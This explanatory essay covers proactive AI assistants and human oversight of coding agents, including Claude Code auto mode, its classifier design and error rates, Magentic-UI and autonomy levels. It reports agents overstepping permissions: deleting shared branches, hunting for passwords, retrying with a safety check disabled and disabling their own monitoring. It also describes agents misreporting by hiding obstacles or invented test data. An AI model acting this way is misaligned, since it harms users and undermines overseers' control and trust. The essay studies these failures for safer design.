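In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Pulse within 14 days. Its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, directed users to scheduled tasks, which run at times the user chooses. Begeek's *ChatGPT lance un hub dédié pour gérer les tâches programmées* (2026) also described the new page for these tasks as a replacement for Pulse. OpenAI explained that proactive help works best when it is personalised, leads to action and lets users steer it. It mentioned "strong engagement" with tasks inside Pulse but gave no figures for how many people read the cards or acted on them. It had hoped to offer Pulse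 to everyone, but the retirement notice still listed only Pro users.

Scheduled tasks give the user more of the initiative, much as the timer did in the puzzle study. The user decides what the software should do and when, and the software then starts by itself each time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able since August 2026 to set a task to start when an email arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. Users can still let ChatGPT choose the topics by asking for daily suggestions based on past chats and emails.

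The drawback is that users have to think of setting up a task, which Pulse was supposed to make unnecessary. In *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, Bonifacic (2026) admitted never having thought of asking the chatbot to do something in the future.

### Does unrequested help make people think or steer them?

Supporters of proactive assistance argue that it can point out things people would otherwise overlook. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) cites a study by Drosos and colleagues in which unprompted "provocations" restored critical thinking that passive AI assistance had reduced.

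Xie and Qi, of the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, tested a similar idea on people who were bored with their recommendations but could not say what they wanted instead. After about 20 posts, their program offers to describe what the feed has been showing, for example that 75% of it is food and fashion. It then suggests a few directions to click on, asks at most one further question, and gradually mixes in new content.

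In a lab study with 28 people, those using a program that started the interaction explored an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves, and rated their discoveries as more serendipitous. But the program also let people click on suggestions, while chat users typed a median of 73 characters. Clickable suggestions might have helped just as much if users had made a request first.

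Seeing more categories also does not mean people chose more independently. A bored user who clicks on "travel" is choosing from a few directions the software wrote. Users can type something else, but the median user of the program typed nothing.

In the Codellaborator study, by contrast, half of the students came to rely on the assistant and became observers who reviewed its code. Some welcomed having more time for the overall design, while others felt they understood their own program less. One noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written".

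These findings are compatible because the assistants offered different kinds of help. An unrequested edit takes the task initiative, and the person can accept it without doing the reasoning that a provocation, like the questions from Maes's tutors, leaves to them. A designer who wants people to think should therefore prefer unprompted questions or objections to unprompted solutions, even though the solutions will often seem more helpful at the time.

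### The privacy cost of watching

An assistant has to observe people to know when to leave them alone, so one that rarely speaks may collect as much information as one that interrupts constantly. It can also infer things that people never chose to share. When an early version of Xie and Qi's program told a participant that they tended to pause on travel posts, the participant replied, "I didn't even notice that myself". Nine of the 12 people in that test preferred a program that commented after several minutes of browsing. One said that comments after every refresh would feel "like someone looking over my shoulder".

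Pulse required users to turn on ChatGPT's memory. Access to Gmail and Google Calendar was off by default, but users could let ChatGPT read both in the background. OpenAI said it would not train models on the content of either, but it could train on Pulse conversations in the user's history if the user had left the general training setting on. These choices protect the account holder better than they protect other people. Someone who writes to a Gmail user has no say in whether ChatGPT reads the message, and an assistant that follows a meeting processes everyone's remarks, including those it never responds to.

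Designers can limit what such an assistant sees. The Slack version of scheduled tasks works only in channels to which the user has added ChatGPT. A classifier as small as the one in DiscussLLM could plausibly run on a person's own computer and send the conversation to a larger model only when it predicts that the assistant should speak. With both measures, the assistant misses chances to help with things it has not observed.

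### Predicting a need and understanding it

More observation would improve an assistant's predictions, but Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that predicting a need is different from understanding it. Suppose a planning assistant correctly predicts that a student will put off her thesis chapter again, and offers to set aside two hours for it. If she is avoiding the chapter because her data contradict her argument, the offer won't help her, even though the prediction was correct.

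A system can estimate probabilities only for the possibilities it represents. It may be 95% sure that a student needs more time because the only alternatives it considered were a reminder and a break. That estimate doesn't account for any explanation the system left out. Kaur and colleagues call such gaps "unknown unknowns" when neither the user nor the system is aware of them. They think the most valuable proactive help would reveal these gaps, for instance by asking a question that nobody has considered.

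They therefore want designers to match an assistant's commitment to how well it can justify its understanding. Commitment here means how much an action changes and how hard it is to undo. An assistant with weak understanding may ask or explore but should avoid anything irreversible. They would also judge an intervention by whether it was justified at the time, since a reckless one may turn out well by luck.

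Kaur and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that the main problem is managing the interaction and limiting what the assistant may do. On this view, a misunderstanding does little harm if the assistant chooses its moments well, stays within its permissions and is easy to overrule. They reply that these controls are necessary but do not establish whether the assistant understands enough to step in at all. Their own proposal has a practical gap, because they leave open how a system could represent the quality of its understanding. Unless the system can estimate that quality, a designer cannot make the assistant's level of commitment depend on it.

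Making offers easy to correct can make up for much of this. The student can answer that time isn't the problem, which gives the assistant the explanation it lacked. But this works only if the person checks the offer closely enough to notice its mistakes, and a programmer who has stopped reading the assistant's code may miss them.

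## Coding and computer-use agents: approval, interruption and overreach

A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The person who delegated the task may be doing something else, and the agent may make hundreds of small decisions before anyone looks at the result. Designers have to choose which of those decisions to bring to the person, and when.

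### One coding task from request to review

In an invented example, Ines maintains a theatre's booking website. Some customers are getting two confirmation emails for one order, and she asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

| Stage | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ines describes the fault. | Ines |
| Plan review | The agent proposes to add a check to the email code, write a test and delete duplicate orders from the database. Ines removes the deletion. | The agent takes the task initiative by proposing a plan, and Ines takes it back when she changes the plan. |
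| Approval prompts | The agent asks before it edits a file, runs the test and installs a package. Ines approves each time. | The agent, because it chooses each action. Ines can only refuse. |
| Question | The agent asks whether someone who books twice within a minute should get one email or two. | The agent takes the dialogue initiative, and Ines makes the decision. |
| Interruption | Ines notices that the agent is rewriting all the email code. She stops it and tells it to change one function. | Ines takes both leads. |
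| Final review | The agent summarises its work. Ines reads the changes, makes a trial booking and asks for another test. | The agent chooses what the summary mentions, then Ines leads. |

At an approval prompt, the agent waits for Ines's answer, but it has chosen both the action and when to ask, so she has less control than she appears to. She has more influence at the plan review, where she can change what the agent will do, although this comes before the agent has run into any problems. She can interrupt only if she is watching. The final review comes too late to prevent anything she cannot undo, such as an email to every customer.

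### How people supervise Claude Code

For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code then asked for approval before every file change and command. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, this meant that users could not start a large task and walk away. They could, however, choose to approve everything automatically:

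| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approved every action automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns they interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

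Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. In its account, new users have little reason to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the data do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start or given it different work.

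The agent limits its own freedom too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude also sorted the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns:

| Why the agent stopped | Why the user interrupted |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) |
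| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To ask for passwords or other access (12%) | They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) |
| To get approval (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

The agent offered the user a choice three times as often as it asked for approval, and offering a choice gives the user more of the task initiative. The agent also asked more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it can partly detect its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong time.

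### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the proposed commands if 97% of them were harmless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on a coding task and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

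| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

Participants refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse, but it cannot explain why they missed five out of six at the beginning. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. A developer whose own database is at risk may read prompts more carefully, so the 13.6% refusal rate is a poor estimate of how often professionals catch such commands at work.

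Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Without an automatic check, those users would probably have had no check.

### How auto mode decides

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

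1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Changes to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records each change.
3. Everything else, including most commands and any change outside the project, goes to a classifier.

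The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it evaluates it again, reasoning at length before making the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve an action, and malicious instructions on a web page cannot reach it directly. But the classifier also cannot check some facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

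After a block, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The agent keeps the task initiative after most blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

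### What the error rates measure

Anthropic tested an early version on real actions by its employees' agents and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the second stage prevents about 81 needless blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is only nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

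besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a different test, in which auto mode did far worse. The test used 128 scenarios based on routine jobs, such as restarting a service or cleaning up branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage the agent could do. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, or 81%. Some of the 142 never reached the classifier because they fell into the first two tiers, but the classifier still missed 70% of those that did.

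These results differ partly because the testers' experiment used clearly dangerous commands, while the 128 scenarios often depended on what a vague instruction allowed. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own misses, where the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

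Anthropic has since improved auto mode, reducing the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7% in a set designed by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

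### Magentic-UI: sharing the plan and the browser

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental interface, built by Microsoft researchers, for agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It lets users contribute in more ways than approving or refusing.

A coordinating agent first asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and work starts only after the user accepts the plan. For example, a user who asks for a laptop charger can change the shop in the plan before the agent searches the wrong one.

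While the agents work, the user can pause them or take over the browser, make a change and hand it back. The coordinator can also assign a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA, but its instructions are to try the other agents first. The designers chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when to interrupt the user. If the plan stops working, the coordinator writes a new one for the user to approve.

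Approval prompts depend on whether an action can be undone. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could open a menu or pay for a flight, so a language model judges each click.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files or code. A language model played the user:

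| | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
| User played by a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The simulated user with extra information had a human-written plan for solving each task. Besides answering the agents' few requests for help, this user commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agents produced none. The experiment does not show how much each kind of help contributed, so the large gain is not strong evidence for asking sparingly. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so current agents would probably need less help with the same questions.

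Twelve people then tried the interface for an hour, running three tasks at once. Many edited the plans to add personal preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested. Four wanted the option to redirect the agent when it asked for approval, in addition to approving or refusing.

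Some participants accepted doubtful work even though they had many opportunities to check it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends shared control to the conversation history that a model uses. Its prototype displays the messages as a map, on which the user can exclude an abandoned idea so that it no longer affects later replies. The AI can suggest moving a side topic to its own branch, but the move happens only if the user approves.

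### Showing the choices an agent did not make

An agent that never interrupts must still decide every detail the user left out. In an example from *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website and finds it correct, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door. Reviewing the agent's actions does not help, because nothing prompts the teacher to think about where the children live.

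Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose letting the agent finish, then showing the user its main decision points and what other choices would have produced. They tested this on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. For one question, whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, nine defensible analyses of the same data gave answers ranging from a negative effect to a positive one.

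Each participant stated a belief, saw results that they thought an AI had produced, and stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for another they saw three or all nine analyses. The researchers measured how far the participants moved towards the extreme result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

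Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. Showing several analyses lowered the weight by an estimated 0.28, so that person would end at about 3.

Participants also spent over two minutes longer on the results and reported more mental effort. Nine analyses had little advantage over three. When asked what they would do next, only six people named a specific alternative to a choice in the analysis, which suggests that most users will not find such alternatives by themselves.

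The single analysis was always the most extreme in one direction or the other, so the benefit in the experiment is probably larger than it would be for an ordinary result. People wrote the nine analyses, and an agent might choose worse alternatives. The method suits a price estimate or a report better than a purchase, because the user needs to see the other choices before the agent spends the money, and the agent still has to stop and ask before any irreversible step.

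### Defining autonomy by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role. Applied to the theatre website, they are:

| Level | User's role | What Ines does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when she asks. |
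| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent share the planning and the work, and she can take over its part. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise influence it. |

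Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, like the roboticists who separated a robot's ability from its authority. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a simple one that only does calculations may run all day unsupervised. They do not assume that more user involvement is always better, because a user who finds the material too complex to understand may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

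"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew a certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a different environment. To find the level, evaluators would run the agent without help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent passed a set standard.

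This test conflicts with their main argument. Suppose the standard is completing 80% of tasks, and an agent completes 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice. It would be at level 3. If the developer then installed a stronger model that completed 85% alone, the agent would move to level 5, even if it had to consult the user as often as before. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but a certificate is supposed to limit what the agent may do without help.

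Ines was a collaborator during planning and an approver during the prompts, so no single level describes her whole session. Experienced Claude Code users are also hard to place, because they approve actions automatically, like observers, but can redirect the agent whenever they like. The levels are more useful for describing one stage of a task or setting a limit than for labelling a product.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help organisations assess the risks of agents they build, and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. But the difference between levels 4 and 5 depends on how carefully the approver reads. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". If people approve dangerous commands as readily as the testers did, an agent at level 4 is only slightly safer than one at level 5.

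### Doing more than the user asked

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents took too much initiative. Its examples of what auto mode should block include:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". It tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.
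- An agent without access to a service searched the computer for other passwords instead of asking for permission.
- A safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, so it tried again with the check turned off.

In each case the agent was pursuing the user's goal, but it wrongly treated that goal as permission to do anything that would achieve it. Similarly, Ines asked for an end to duplicate emails. Deleting the duplicate orders might have stopped them, but the theatre may need those records for refunds.

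The problem persists in better models. In October 2026, OpenAI described recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had given them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

### Leaving obstacles unmentioned

An agent can also take too little initiative by failing to tell the user about a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

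Suppose that Ines wants the agent to test its fix on last month's orders, but the file is missing. The agent invents ten orders, runs the test on those and reports that the fix works. An approval prompt or a classifier probably wouldn't stop this, because creating a test file is harmless. The mistake is that the report doesn't mention that the orders were invented, so Ines has no reason to doubt the result.

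She could find the problem by reading the test, but people delegate long tasks partly to avoid checking every file. The agent therefore needs to take the dialogue initiative when it hits an obstacle, or at the latest in its final report. Allen called this unsolicited reporting.

### Failing a task or using judgement

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide model development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

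Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results on how models trained on it would behave.

The main advantage of such a rule is that people can predict what an agent will do at a boundary. It would have stopped the agent that turned off the safety check, without anyone having to judge whether the check mattered. It also leaves exceptions to a person, who may know why the rule exists.

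Strict checks leave some work unfinished, sometimes for no good reason. Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent that takes 500 of them has about an 87% chance of at least one needless block, if the errors are independent. If the agent had to give up at the first block, most long tasks would fail even when it had done nothing wrong. Strict checks can also reduce safety if people respond by switching them off. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks.

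Anthropic's design leaves more to the agent's judgement. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people mainly need to be able to monitor agents and step in. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the testers supports the first claim.

An agent's judgement is most harmful when it is wrong about what the user would allow. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which it treated as another way to finish the job. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. If auto mode's classifier had allowed it, the user could have deleted the page but not any copies others had made.

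The two positions overlap, because Anthropic also tells a blocked agent not to get around the block. They differ over how far an agent may look for another route by itself. Saving the report in the project folder would be a reasonable alternative, since nobody else could see it and the user could easily delete it. An agent can use its judgement for steps like that, while the stricter rule makes more sense for actions that are irreversible or affect other people.

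Microsoft's rule also works only if the agent reports the failure. If Ines's agent stops because it lacks permission to access the live email system, she can grant that permission or test the fix herself. If its summary leaves this out, she may put an untested fix on the website, and customers may be the first to notice that it does not work.
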